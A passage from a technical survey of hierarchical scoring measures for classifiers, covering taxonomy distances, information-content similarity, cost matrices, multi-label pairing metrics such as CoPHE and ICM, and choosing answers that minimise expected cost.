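Adding Carnivore to this tree changes none of these numbers, because Carnivore has the same probability as Mammal and the link between them has length zero. If the tree also contained rabbits, Carnivore would be rarer than Mammal, and adding it would bring sheepdog and Siamese closer together. That seems right, because the new category would reflect something that cats and dogs share and rabbits lack. The distance from sheepdog to barn owl would not change, since their common ancestor is the root either way.

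The columns for 90% dogs show the drawback of this. Lin similarity between sheepdog and poodle falls from 0.67 to 0.13, because being a dog carries little information in a collection made up almost entirely of dogs. The two owls, now very rare, have a similarity of 0.83. Confusing the two dogs and confusing the two owls are both sibling errors at the same depth, and they scored the same under equal frequencies.

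Jiang–Conrath distance behaves better here, since the distance between two siblings depends only on how their parent divides, and Dog still divides in half. But it penalizes vague answers only lightly. For a sheepdog, "animal" is now at a distance of 1.15 and "poodle" at 2.00. This makes some sense, because if nine animals in ten are dogs, "animal" leaves little open apart from the breed, while "poodle" gets the breed wrong. Still, an evaluator who wants breeds would find it strange that adding more dog photographs makes "animal" a better answer than "poodle".

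Information content thus makes scores depend less on the arbitrary choices of whoever drew the taxonomy and more on those of whoever collected the data. Two evaluators with the same tree and the same answers get different scores if the class frequencies in their data differ. Taking the frequencies from a fixed reference population instead of the test set would avoid this, though someone would still have to choose the population.

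### Calibrating an arbitrary taxonomy

Dekel, one of the three researchers who introduced the tree-induced error in 2004, later criticised it because two reasonable taxonomies of the same subject can give arbitrarily different distances, depending on which regions an editor makes deep and which flat. His example splits classical music into Vivaldi and non-Vivaldi. Answering "classical music" for a non-Vivaldi piece leaves out almost nothing, while the same answer for a Vivaldi concerto omits real detail, yet the path distance is one link in both cases.

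Dekel's 2009 proposal keeps the taxonomy and sets the length of each link from the data, using the log-probability of the child given the parent. His loss therefore has the same formula as Jiang–Conrath distance. If 1% of classical pieces were by Vivaldi, the vague answer would have a loss of 6.64 for a Vivaldi piece and 0.01 for any other, using base-2 logarithms.

The loss depends on the true probabilities of the categories, which can only be estimated. Putting sample frequencies into the logarithm gives a biased estimate, so Dekel uses waiting times instead. The method shuffles the items and, starting after the one being scored, counts how many go by before one belongs to the predicted category. If k items go by, it computes the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k. Rarer categories tend to have longer waits and larger sums. Averaged over random samples, the sum is exactly −log P, where log is the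 natural logarithm. Doing the same for the common ancestor gives an estimate of the loss, up to a constant that is the same for all classifiers. The method fails if no later item belongs to the category, but with 2,500 items and no predicted category rarer than 1%, the resulting bias is less than 0.0004.

The same idea underlies the Information Contrast Model, a measure for items with several labels. The correction may matter less in practice than in theory, since Bertinetto and colleagues found that using Jiang–Conrath distance changed little in their comparison of image classifiers.

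Calibration also leaves the taxonomy's grouping unchanged. It can shorten the link between Vivaldi and classical music, but if an editor had filed Vivaldi under jazz, the loss would score the two as closely related. Whether the grouping is good depends on how alike the grouped items are.

### Whether closeness in the tree tracks likeness

Researchers usually test a WordNet-based score by computing it for pairs of nouns and correlating the results with people's average similarity ratings. In 1965 Rubenstein and Goodenough had 51 people rate 65 pairs for similarity of meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4, and in 1991 Miller and Charles had 38 students rate 30 of those pairs. The students' average rating was 3.92 for "car" and "automobile" and 0.08 for "noon" and "string". When Resnik repeated the 1991 experiment with ten people, their individual ratings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the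 students' averages, which is a rough ceiling for how well a WordNet-based score can be expected to correlate.

Measures based on information content did best in the early comparisons. On 28 of the pairs, Resnik got a correlation of 0.79 for his measure and 0.66 for path length. On all 30, Jiang and Conrath got 0.83 for their distance, 0.79 for Resnik's measure and 0.60 for path length. Their distance also adjusts each link for depth and density (the number of children). Without those adjustments it got 0.81, so depth and density add very little once links are measured by information content. Lin reported 0.83 for his own measure and 0.80 for Wu–Palmer similarity.

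Budanitsky and Hirst later tested five measures using the same procedure, version of WordNet and word counts. Two use path length. Hirst and St-Onge's measure starts from a constant and subtracts the length of the path and the number of times it changes direction. Leacock and Chodorow's is the negative logarithm of the ratio of the path length to twice the depth of the hierarchy.

| Measure | Correlation, 30 pairs | Correlation, 65 pairs |
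| --- | --- | --- |
| Hirst and St-Onge (path length and direction) | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| Leacock and Chodorow (logarithm of path length) | 0.816 | 0.838 |
| Resnik | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| Lin | 0.829 | 0.819 |
| Jiang and Conrath | 0.850 | 0.781 |

None of the differences within either column is statistically significant at the 5% level. Leacock and Chodorow's measure, which puts path length on a logarithmic scale, has the highest figure for the larger set. Taking the logarithm does not change which of two pairs is closer, but it can make the scores match human ratings better. The earlier studies also gave a similarity of zero to pairs in separate parts of WordNet, such as "journey" and "car", while Budanitsky and Hirst joined the parts under one root. The poor results for path length in the 1990s therefore seem to be due largely to the scale and the missing root, and less to the lengths themselves.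 Resnik had already noticed that Leacock and Chodorow's measure beat his on these pairs, though his did better on a larger set he assembled later.

A correlation of about 0.8 supports the assumption less strongly than it appears to. The human ratings in Lin's data fall into two groups, with fourteen word pairs rated 2.82 or higher out of 4 and the other fourteen rated 1.68 or lower. The correlation between Wu–Palmer similarity and the ratings is about 0.6 within the upper group and about 0.4 within the lower group. Narrowing the range always lowers correlations, which surely explains some of this drop. But the drop also suggests that the measures are better at telling near-synonyms from unrelated words than at ranking pairs within either group. A graded score needs these finer comparisons because it mostly ranks wrong answers against one another. Wu–Palmer similarity can also misorder pairs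 from different groups. In Lin's figures, it is 0.55 for "lad" and "wizard", which people rated 0.42, and 0.33 for "food" and "fruit", which they rated 3.08.

Some mismatches between taxonomy distance and people's similarity ratings come from the taxonomy itself. People rated the similarity of "furnace" and "stove" at 3.11, but WordNet (version 1.5) files them in distant branches whose closest common ancestor is "artifact". Jiang and Conrath's measure therefore gave the pair about the same similarity as "journey" and "car", which people rated 1.16. Removing the furnace-stove pair raised the measure's correlation with the human ratings from 0.83 to 0.87. Reweighting the links would not have helped, because the problem is where WordNet places the categories. Jiang and Conrath suggest moving "furnace" under "device" or "appliance".

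People usually design taxonomies for purposes other than capturing similarity. Biological taxonomy follows descent, so it puts dolphins nearer to bats than to sharks. That is the relevant kind of similarity for a geneticist, but someone sorting underwater photographs could understandably confuse a dolphin with a shark, and a score based on biological taxonomy would penalise that mistake heavily.

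Budanitsky and Hirst were themselves wary of the ratings, because there were few of them and the raters saw words rather than particular meanings. The measures compare two words by their most similar pair of meanings, which can give badly wrong scores. Resnik's measure scored "tobacco" as closer to "horse" than to "alcohol", because "horse" is slang for heroin. This weakness matters less for scoring classifiers, whose categories are already nodes in the taxonomy.

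They therefore also tested the five measures on a task. They took 500 articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and replaced about one word in 200 with a similarly spelled word, such as "cage" for "case". A program then used each measure in turn to look for words unrelated to anything nearby. When it searched five paragraphs at a time, its F1 for spotting suspicious words was 0.141 with Jiang–Conrath distance and 0.072 with Resnik's measure, though the two measures' correlations with the ratings on the 65 pairs had been almost identical (0.781 and 0.779). Agreement with human ratings is thus a poor guide to which measure will work best on a task, at least with ratings this sparse.

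### Whether likeness tracks harm

Taxonomy distance could match human judgements of similarity perfectly and still be a poor measure of harm. The death cap, which is deadly, and Caesar's mushroom, which is edible, both belong to the genus *Amanita*. The field mushroom, also edible, belongs to a different family in the same order. In a taxonomy of species, genera, families and orders, the two *Amanita* species are 2 links apart, and each is 6 links from the field mushroom. Yet eating a death cap mistaken for Caesar's mushroom can be fatal, while confusing the two edible species hardly matters.

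The direction of the error matters too. Calling a death cap a Caesar's mushroom may kill somebody, but the reverse mistake only wastes an edible mushroom. Path distance, Lin similarity and Jiang–Conrath distance are all symmetric, so they give both errors the same value.

The most direct repair is to write the costs down. A cost matrix is a table with a row for each true category and a column for each possible answer, and each cell holds the cost of giving that answer when that category is the truth. The forager's might look like this, with invented numbers:

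| True species | Answer "Caesar's mushroom" | Answer "field mushroom" | Answer "death cap" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesar's mushroom | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| field mushroom | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| death cap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Suppose two classifiers make ten errors each on the same test set. The first labels ten Caesar's mushrooms as field mushrooms, for a total path distance of 60 and a total harm score of 10. The second labels ten death caps as Caesar's mushrooms, for a total path distance of 20 and a total harm score of 10,000. Both have the same accuracy, and path distance ranks the second higher even though its errors would poison people who ate the mushrooms.

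Exact match and path distance can both be written as cost matrices. For exact match, every cell off the diagonal is 1. For path distance, each cell is the number of links between two categories in the taxonomy. A taxonomy therefore fills in the matrix without anyone having to judge each error. That is a large part of its appeal, because the matrix grows with the square of the number of categories. Eight categories need 56 off-diagonal values, while the 10,184 image categories in Deng and colleagues' experiment would need nearly 104 million, too many for anyone to set one by one.

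As a compromise, users can keep the tree form but draw the tree themselves. The forager could put Edible and Deadly at the top and the species underneath. With separate costs for moving up and down a link, as in Mekala and Gupta's distance, this tree reproduces the table above exactly. Leaving Deadly costs 999, entering it costs 5, stepping down to either edible species costs 1, and everything else is free. A tree cannot express every possible table, since the example tree's 14 links allow only 28 costs, two for each link, and the table has 56 cells. But it can express many useful tables with far fewer decisions.

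No single tree will suit every use, though. Lanus, Wolodkin and Freeman (2025), in *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation*, give the example of a classifier that mislabels a house cat. For work on DNA, "dog" is a worse answer than "jaguar". For an animal control service using a trail camera, "jaguar" is likely to be worse, since it would send people out after a dangerous animal that isn't there.

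### Scoring trees with chosen weights

Lanus and colleagues turn this into a scoring method. The evaluator puts a weight on every link, with the one requirement that the weights on each path from the root to a leaf add up to 1. An answer earns a reward equal to the total weight from the root down to the lowest common ancestor. It pays a penalty equal to the total weight on the path between the answer and the truth. The score rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1:

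```
score = (reward − penalty + 2) / 3
```

They compare three ways of distributing the weight. "Decreasing" weights put 90% on the links leaving the root and less on each level below. "Increasing" weights put only 10% there and more on each level below. "Non-increasing" weights lie in between and spread the weight roughly evenly. For the example tree, one possible set for each strategy, listed from the top level down, gives these scores for a sheepdog:

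| Answer | Decreasing (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | Even (one third each) | Increasing (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| poodle | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| mammal | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Siamese | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| barn owl | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Weights that decrease with depth heavily penalize errors that cross the first split and penalize nearly all others only lightly. The answer "Siamese cat" gets 0.90 because it is at least a mammal. These weights would suit a user who mainly needs the broad category right. Weights that increase with depth penalize wrong detail more, so "mammal" outscores "poodle", and a system that isn't sure of the breed scores higher by giving a broader category.

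The researchers tried the strategies on four imaginary classifiers and a tree of eleven categories below the root. One classifier was always right, and another always chose a category as far away as possible. A "cautious" one tended to answer with a parent or grandparent of the true category, and an "aggressive" one with a child, grandchild or sibling. The cautious and aggressive classifiers both had an accuracy of 0.18. With decreasing weights, the cautious one scored 0.95 and the aggressive one 0.97; with non-increasing weights, 0.75 and 0.76; and with increasing weights, 0.53 and 0.46. The choice of weights can therefore change which classifier scores higher, but the gaps are small even though these two were designed to make opposite kinds of errors.

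The basic score gives a correct answer above the leaves less than 1. To fix this, Lanus and colleagues divide by the best score available, either for the true category or for the predicted one. With increasing weights and division by the predicted category's best score, they report 0.77 for the classifier that is always far off and 0.62 for the cautious one. They conclude that evaluators must design scoring trees with care, but the averaging or a calculation error is a more likely cause of the 0.77 than the weights. The far-off classifier predicts only leaves, whose best score is 1, so by the published definition the division should have left its score at the original 0.10.

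Taxonomy distance can't score every error in object detection, where a system must also find the objects in an image. A missed pedestrian, for example, has no predicted category and therefore no distance to measure. Lanus and colleagues give such errors a fixed score, which the evaluator can set below that of the worst misclassification. They have not yet tested their scoring method on real classifiers, and they leave the method for choosing the weights to future work. Until there is one, the people who will use the system's answers have to choose the weights.

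## Categories with several parents and items with several labels

The measures described so far compare one answer with one true category in a tree, where a single path joins the two. But many categories in Wikipedia and in biologists' ontology of cell types have several parents, and an item may also have several true labels. A newspaper article can belong under both politics and economics, and a hospital discharge summary often has several diagnosis codes.

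### Several routes between two categories

Suppose a farmer adds the category Working animal to the example tree, directly under Animal. The farmer puts sheepdogs and Siamese cats, which catch mice, in it while also keeping both breeds in their old places. Sheepdog and Siamese now have two lowest common ancestors, Mammal and Working animal, because neither category contains the other. The route between the breeds has 4 links through Mammal and 2 through Working animal.

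Kosmopoulos and colleagues think it is reasonable to use the shortest route. By that rule, "Siamese" is now as close to sheepdog as "poodle" is, which may be right for the farmer's purposes but would seem odd to a vet. Depth also becomes ambiguous, because a sheepdog is 3 links below the root through Dog and 2 through Working animal. With the root counted, the Wu–Palmer similarity of sheepdog and Siamese is 0.50 if depth follows the longest route and 0.67 if it follows the shortest.

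Hierarchical F1 needs no such choice, because its ancestor sets include the ancestors on every path. The score of "Siamese" rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but that of "poodle" falls from 0.75 to 0.67 because the sheepdog has gained an ancestor that the poodle lacks. Kosmopoulos and colleagues object to this effect. In their test case, the F1 of a wrong answer drops from 0.67 to 0.57 only because the answer has a second parent. Their lowest-common-ancestor F1 uses only the categories on the shortest paths to the common ancestor, and stays at 0.50 in the same case.

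Some researchers turn the ontology back into a tree. *Climbing the label tree* (2025) does this for medical images, using a fixed rule that also reduces each image to one true leaf. All the ordinary measures then work, but which errors count as near misses depends on the rule. Wikipedia's categories contain loops, in which a category is its own ancestor, so they need repair before scoring. *LSHTC* (Partalas, Kosmopoulos and colleagues, 2015) describes breaking the loops in some of its datasets by ignoring any link back to a category already visited on the way down from the root.

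### The pairing problem

Suppose a photograph shows a sheepdog and a barn owl, and a system answers "poodle" and "snowy owl". Matching the dog labels with each other and the owl labels with each other gives a total path distance of 4, while matching each dog label with an owl label gives 12. The answer doesn't record which label the system meant for which animal. If the photograph shows only a sheepdog and the system answers "poodle" and "Siamese", the second label might be another guess at the dog or a claim that there is also a cat.

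If annotators attach each medical code to a phrase in the text, an evaluator can pair the predicted and true codes for that phrase and compare them. The Edinburgh Language Technology Group's *A Hierarchical Evaluation Metric for Document Classification* explains that this is impossible when the codes belong to the document as a whole.

Graph Induced Error, which the organisers of a text classification challenge used in 2011, pairs predicted labels with true labels to minimise the total distance. Each label may be paired at most once, and any label left over adds a fixed penalty. Kosmopoulos and colleagues show that a standard minimum-cost flow algorithm solves this problem.

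The paper tests Graph Induced Error on a case that can be restated with animals. Animal has one child, Dog, which has three breeds, sheepdog, poodle and terrier. The correct label is "sheepdog", the system answers "poodle" and "terrier", and the penalty for an unpaired label is 5. One wrong breed is paired with sheepdog at a distance of 2 and the other is left unpaired, so the error is 2 + 5 = 7. The penalty makes up most of this total, even though both answers are siblings of the correct label.

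Their extension, Multi-label Graph Induced Accuracy, lets a label take part in several pairs. Both wrong breeds now pair with sheepdog, for a total of 4. The measure then divides by the total that would result if every label went unmatched, here 3 × 5 = 15, and subtracts from 1:

```
accuracy = 1 − 4 / 15 = 0.73
```

That is a generous score for two wrong answers, and it depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 10 it would be 0.87.

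Hierarchical precision and recall need no pairing, because they compare whole sets of ancestors. The lowest-common-ancestor versions use a kind of pairing to trim those sets. For each true label, the evaluator finds the nearest predicted label and their lowest common ancestor, then does the same for each predicted label. The sets contain only the categories needed to connect the labels to these common ancestors. In this case Animal drops out:

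| Measure | Set for the truth | Set for the answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ancestors | Animal, Dog, sheepdog | Animal, Dog, poodle, terrier | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Lowest common ancestors | Dog, sheepdog | Dog, poodle, terrier | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the photograph shows a poodle and a terrier and the system answers only "sheepdog", precision and recall swap values. Both pairing measures stay the same, so they cannot show whether a system lists too many labels or too few.

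With the trimmed sets, the score also depends on how far an extra label is from the truth. In the original example tree, suppose the truth is "sheepdog" and the two answers are "sheepdog, poodle" and "sheepdog, cat". Each answer adds one category to the ancestor set, so hierarchical F1 is 0.89 for both. The lowest-common-ancestor F1 is 0.80 with the poodle and 0.67 with the cat.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues recommend this measure over their own pairing measure, mainly because adding up distances counts the same links several times when labels share a route. But when categories have several lowest common ancestors, the score depends on which of them go into the sets. In one of their examples, F1 is 0.60 with all of them and 0.50 with only the necessary ones. Finding the best selection makes this measure harder to compute, so they use an approximation.

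### Re-ranking the text classification challenges

To see whether the choice of measure matters in practice, Kosmopoulos and colleagues rescored systems from the 2011 and 2012 rounds of the challenge. One dataset came from the Open Directory Project, a human-edited web directory. It had 27,875 categories in a tree and an average of 1.02 labels per page. Another, DBpedia Small, used Wikipedia abstracts. It had 36,504 categories, which could have several parents, and an average of 1.86 labels per abstract.

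They compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy. Symmetric difference is the number of ancestors that appear in only one of the two sets. For single labels in a tree, it equals path distance.

| Measure | Web directory, 2011 (15 systems) | DBpedia Small, 2011 (7 systems) | DBpedia Small, 2012 (17 systems) |
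| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph Induced Error | 0.83 | −0.14 | 0.66 |
| Symmetric difference | 0.79 | −0.14 | 0.49 |
| Multi-label Graph Induced Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Hierarchical F1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Lowest-common-ancestor F1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

(Two figures in the middle column look too low. Going by the scores in the paper, the lowest-common-ancestor F1 ranked the seven systems exactly as accuracy did, so its correlation should be 1, and the figure for Multi-label Graph Induced Accuracy should be 0.90.)

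On the web directory, where nearly every page has one label, all the rankings stay close to the ranking by accuracy. A correlation of 0.87 means that two rankings put 98 of the 105 pairs of systems in the same order. Most exceptions are systems that gave more than one label. One that averaged 1.22 labels per page ranked fifth by accuracy and tenth by Graph Induced Error.

On DBpedia Small in 2011, Graph Induced Error ranked 12 of the 21 pairs of systems in the opposite order from accuracy. The system with the lowest Graph Induced Error assigned an average of 1.11 labels per abstract and ranked fifth by accuracy, while the most accurate system assigned 2.04 and ranked fifth by Graph Induced Error. Kosmopoulos and colleagues explain that Graph Induced Error and symmetric difference add up errors without crediting correct labels, so they tend to penalize systems that assign more labels.

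The negative correlation comes from only seven systems, and the next year, with 17 systems, the correlation was 0.66. But the bias is probably real, because it also appeared on a much larger Wikipedia dataset in 2012. There the system that assigned the most labels per abstract (3.9, against a true average of 3.3) ranked first of six by accuracy and last by Graph Induced Error.

One 2012 entry assigned an average of 10.6 labels per abstract on DBpedia Small, where the true average was 1.9. It ranked last of 17 by accuracy, at 0.047, and last by Graph Induced Error, at 25.8 against 9.1 for the next worst. But it ranked fourth by symmetric difference, sixth by hierarchical F1 and ninth by lowest-common-ancestor F1.

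The system listed every category on the path from the root to its chosen leaf. Accuracy counts all the internal categories as wrong labels, and Graph Induced Error penalizes most of them. The overlap measures compare ancestor sets, which contain those categories anyway, so listing them doesn't change the score. They seem fairer here, since a few lines of code could remove the ancestors and leave an ordinary, fairly good set of answers.

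Kosmopoulos and colleagues conclude that flat measures often misidentify the better system. Their results show that the measures disagree, but not which ranking is wrong, because the study had no independent evidence of which systems serve users better.

### Too many labels in one family

Ancestor sets are less helpful when a system lists several siblings, because a set contains each ancestor only once, however many labels share it. In *CoPHE*, Falis, Dong and colleagues (2021) give an example from ICD-9, a classification of diseases and procedures. Code 401, for hypertension, divides into malignant, benign and unspecified, and a patient can have only one of these. If a system assigns all three, the ancestor set still contains one correct "hypertension".

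CoPHE, short for Count-Preserving Hierarchical Evaluation, replaces the yes-or-no value of each ancestor with a count. If a system predicts x codes in a family and y are true, then:

```
correct = min(x, y)
extra   = max(x − y, 0)
missing = max(y − x, 0)
```

For the three hypertension codes, this gives one correct and two extra. Falis and colleagues work through a larger case in family 364, where the system predicts 364.11, 364.21, 364.3 and 364.41 and the true codes are 364.11, 364.24 and 364.9. Each cell gives the correct, extra and missing codes:

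| Level | Ancestor sets | CoPHE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two digits after the point | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| One digit after the point | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Family (364) | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Total | 4, 4, 2 | 6, 5, 2 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Exact match on the full codes gives an F1 of 0.29. CoPHE records the extra code in the family, but its F1 is higher than that of the ancestor sets because it counts three correct codes in that family, where the sets count one. A CoPHE score below the set-based score therefore means that the prediction has too many or too few codes in some families, but a higher score doesn't rule this out.

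Falis and colleagues scored three models on hospital discharge summaries, using the 50 most frequent codes. The best model's F1 was 64.2 by exact match, 68.5 with ancestor sets and 66.5 with CoPHE. CoPHE was lower than the set-based score for all three models, so they assigned wrong numbers of codes within families. The models ranked in the same order under every measure. CoPHE suits trees such as ICD-9, and Falis and colleagues leave medical ontologies with more general structures to future work. A code with two parents could lead to the same grandparent by two paths, and the method would need a rule for whether to count that grandparent twice.

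Five years later, Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026) criticized hierarchical F1 for the same reason in *GHiML*, while classifying seafloor photographs, which often show several organisms. Their score uses one-to-one pairing again. It converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1, finds the best pairing, and divides by the number of true labels. It then multiplies the result by a factor that shrinks with every extra label, set so that one extra label halves the score.

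Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues (2025) reject one-to-one pairing in *Semantic F1 Scores*, arguing that if "poodle" and "terrier" are equally near to "sheepdog", it is unfair to credit one and discard the other. Their precision is the average similarity of each predicted label to its nearest true label, and their recall is the average similarity of each true label to its nearest predicted label. They tested the measure mainly on emotions and moral values, and only describe how it would work with a hierarchy, where similarity could be 1 / (1 + path distance).

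Xu and colleagues' test tree is equivalent to three dog breeds and two cat breeds under one root. For a sheepdog, the scores for overlong answers, with the root left out of hierarchical F1, are:

| Answer | Hierarchical F1 | Semantic F1 | Xu and colleagues' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all three dog breeds | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| all five breeds | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

The low score in the last column seems right, because a system that lists every breed gives the user no information. But the shrinking factor depends only on the number of extra labels, so an unneeded "poodle" lowers the score as much as an unneeded "Siamese". For extra labels, the score again treats all errors alike, as exact match does.

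Matching in only one direction has another flaw. *All Mistakes Are Not Equal* (2022) adds up the distance from each predicted label to the nearest true label and divides the sum by the number of true labels. A system that predicts nothing gets the best possible score, zero, so this measure should be reported alongside recall.

### The Information Contrast Model

In *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification*, Amigó and Delgado (2022) list six properties that a measure might need and check which measures have them. Some of the properties involve how common a category is, which hierarchical F1 ignores.

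| Property | Hierarchical F1 | Lin and Jiang–Conrath | Information Contrast Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A correct label raises the score | yes | yes | yes |
| A correct label counts for more if the category is rare | no | yes | yes |
| A wrong label costs more if the category is rare | no | yes | yes |
| Among equally common categories, a sibling beats a more distant answer | yes | yes | yes |
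| Another correct label on the same item raises the score | yes | undefined | yes |
| Correct labels on several items beat the same number on one item | yes | undefined | no |

To illustrate the last property, they say that finding one symptom in each of 1,000 patients does more good than finding 1,000 symptoms in one patient. They don't claim that every task needs all six properties, and none of the measures they examined has all six.

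Their own measure, the Information Contrast Model or ICM, extends information content (the rarity of a category, on a logarithmic scale) to sets of labels. The information in two labels together is the sum of their separate values minus that of their lowest common ancestor, so the part they share counts once. The score is then:

```
ICM = 2 × IC(predicted set) + 2 × IC(true set) − 3 × IC(both sets together)
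```

When an item has one true label and one predicted label, the score simplifies to three times the information content of their common ancestor, minus the information content of each label. In the example tree with equally common leaves, if the correct answer is "sheepdog", then predicting "sheepdog" scores 3, "dog" 1, "poodle" 0, "mammal" −1, "Siamese" and "animal" −3, and "barn owl" −6.

ICM needs no pairing, and it still penalizes extra labels more the farther they are from the truth. If the truth is "sheepdog" and the system adds "poodle" to the correct answer, the score falls from 3 to 2. Adding "Siamese" instead lowers it to 1, and adding "barn owl" lowers it to 0. ICM lacks the sixth property because each correct label adds its full information to the score, however many other labels the item has.

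Amigó and Delgado tested the measures on artificial data with 700 categories. Each test compared two damaged copies of the true labels and recorded how often a measure gave the less seriously damaged copy a better score. ICM did so every time in the tests of rarity and hierarchical closeness. Hierarchical F1 did so every time for closeness but only 47% and 42% of the time for rarity, no better than chance. These tests build the properties into the data, so they mostly confirm the algebra.

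The evidence from real data is weaker. Amigó and Delgado scored five simple systems on 36,264 discharge reports from a Spanish hospital, 84% of which had no code for an adverse event. One system, which never assigned a code, had a hierarchical F1 of 0.89, against 0.91 for the best of the five, and an ICM of −2.21, against −1.70 for the best. Both measures put the five systems in the same order, so the case does not show that ICM picks better systems. ICM is nonetheless the official measure of a contest on identifying sexism in memes, and one entry, *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026), reports its results in versions of it.

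ICM handles items with several labels better than categories with several parents. Its formula uses only the deepest common ancestor of each pair of categories, and two ancestors can tie for deepest. In the farmer's ontology, Mammal and Working animal are equally deep, but Working animal is rarer, so its information content is 2, while Mammal's is 1. The answer "Siamese" for a sheepdog scores −3 if the evaluator uses Mammal, and 0, the same as "poodle", if the evaluator uses Working animal.

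## Which answer each score rewards

A system that is certain of the category should name it under any of these scores. If it is uncertain, the best answer depends on the score. For the same photograph, the best answer could be "animal", "dog" or a more specific guess.

### Minimising expected cost

Suppose a system gives a probability for each leaf of the example tree. For photograph A, taken in poor light, it gives sheepdog 0.30, poodle 0.25, Siamese 0.05, Persian 0.05 and barn owl 0.35. The probability of an internal node is the sum of the probabilities of the leaves below it, so Dog has 0.55, Mammal 0.65, Bird 0.35 and Animal 1.

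The expected cost of an answer is its average cost over the possible truths, weighted by their probabilities:

```
expected cost(answer) = sum over truths of P(truth) × cost(answer, truth)
```

The best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost, or the highest expected score if higher is better. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) applies this old principle of decision theory to hierarchical scores. In the paper, "decoding" means choosing an answer from a system's probabilities.

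For photograph A, the answer "dog" is 1 link from the truth if the animal is a dog, 3 links if it is a cat and 5 if it is a barn owl. Its expected path distance is 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.35 × 5 = 2.6. The table gives the same calculation for other answers and scores.

| Answer | Chance that it is true | Expected exact match | Expected path distance | Expected F1, root counted | Expected F1, root left out |
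| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| barn owl | 0.35 | **0.35** | 3.9 | 0.513 | 0.350 |
| sheepdog | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.625 | **0.500** |
| poodle | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 0.613 | 0.483 |
| dog | 0.55 | 0 | **2.6** | **0.629** | 0.480 |
| mammal | 0.65 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.550 | 0.325 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.400 | 0.000 |

Exact match favours "barn owl", the most probable leaf, though the animal is probably a mammal. Path distance makes "barn owl" the worst answer in the table, because it is 6 links from the truth whenever the animal is a mammal. Hierarchical F1 favours "dog" by a narrow margin if the evaluator counts the root, and "sheepdog" if not, so this seemingly minor convention can change which answer a system should give.

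H-loss with equal node costs rewards stopping early, so the best answer is "animal", with an expected loss of exactly 1. "Barn owl" is next at 1.30, and "dog" is at 1.45.

Most systems return the most probable leaf, which is the best answer only under exact match. Plaud and colleagues point out that researchers often use this rule and then report other scores. A low score may then come partly from the decoding rule rather than from the probabilities the model predicts.

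### The majority rule for path distance

*Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification* (Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal, 2015) proved that the best answer under path distance is the deepest node with more than half of the probability. This rule gives the best answer without calculating the expected distance for every node. In photograph A, Mammal (0.65) and Dog (0.55) have more than half and no breed does, so the best answer is "dog".

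To see why, start from the answer "animal" and consider moving it one link down the tree, to some node n. If the truth is n or lies below it, the distance shrinks by one link. Otherwise it grows by one. The expected distance therefore changes by:

```
change = (1 − P(n)) − P(n) = 1 − 2 × P(n)
```

Moving from a node to its child n lowers the expected distance only if P(n), the probability that the true class is n or one of its descendants, is above one half. Two nodes in separate branches cannot both be above one half, so the nodes above one half form a single chain down from the root. Each step down this chain lowers the expected distance. A step off the chain or past its end never helps, because it leads to a node with a probability of one half or less. A node at exactly one half has the same expected distance as its parent.

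For photograph A, the answer "animal" has an expected distance of 3.0. The distance falls to 2.7 for "mammal" and 2.6 for "dog", then rises to 3.0 for "sheepdog". On the other branch, it rises to 3.3 for "bird", 3.6 for "owl" and 3.9 for "barn owl".

Ramaswamy and colleagues found it surprising that the majority rule does not depend on the lengths of the links. If a link has length w, the change is w × (1 − 2 × P(n)), which has the same sign for any positive w. Repairs that stretch or shrink links, such as Sussna's lengths or Jiang–Conrath distance, therefore never change the best answer, though they change the penalty for each error and can change which of two systems scores better.

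The threshold is one half because the penalty for a vague answer is half the penalty for a near miss. If the true class is sheepdog, the penalty is 1 for answering "dog" and 2 for answering "poodle". Ramaswamy and colleagues use this to train classifiers by turning each level of the tree into a problem in which the classifier may abstain, with half the penalty of a wrong answer.

### When only leaves are allowed

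Many classifiers can return only leaves. With path distance on the example tree, the best leaf for photograph A is "sheepdog", which scores 3.0, even though "barn owl" is more probable.

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, studied this setting with ancestor height as the cost. In their four-class example, the most probable class is "rose", but the class with the lowest expected cost is "bus". They also proved that a leaf with a probability above 0.5 has the lowest expected cost of any leaf, whatever the shape of the tree.

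The proof compares the probable leaf i with any other leaf j. Let h be the height of their lowest common ancestor.

- If the truth lies outside that ancestor, both answers cost the same.
- If the truth is i, answering j costs h, so j costs at least h × P(i) from this case alone.
- If the truth is anything else under the ancestor, answering i costs at most h, so i costs at most h × (1 − P(i)) in total.

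When P(i) is above one half, i is cheaper.

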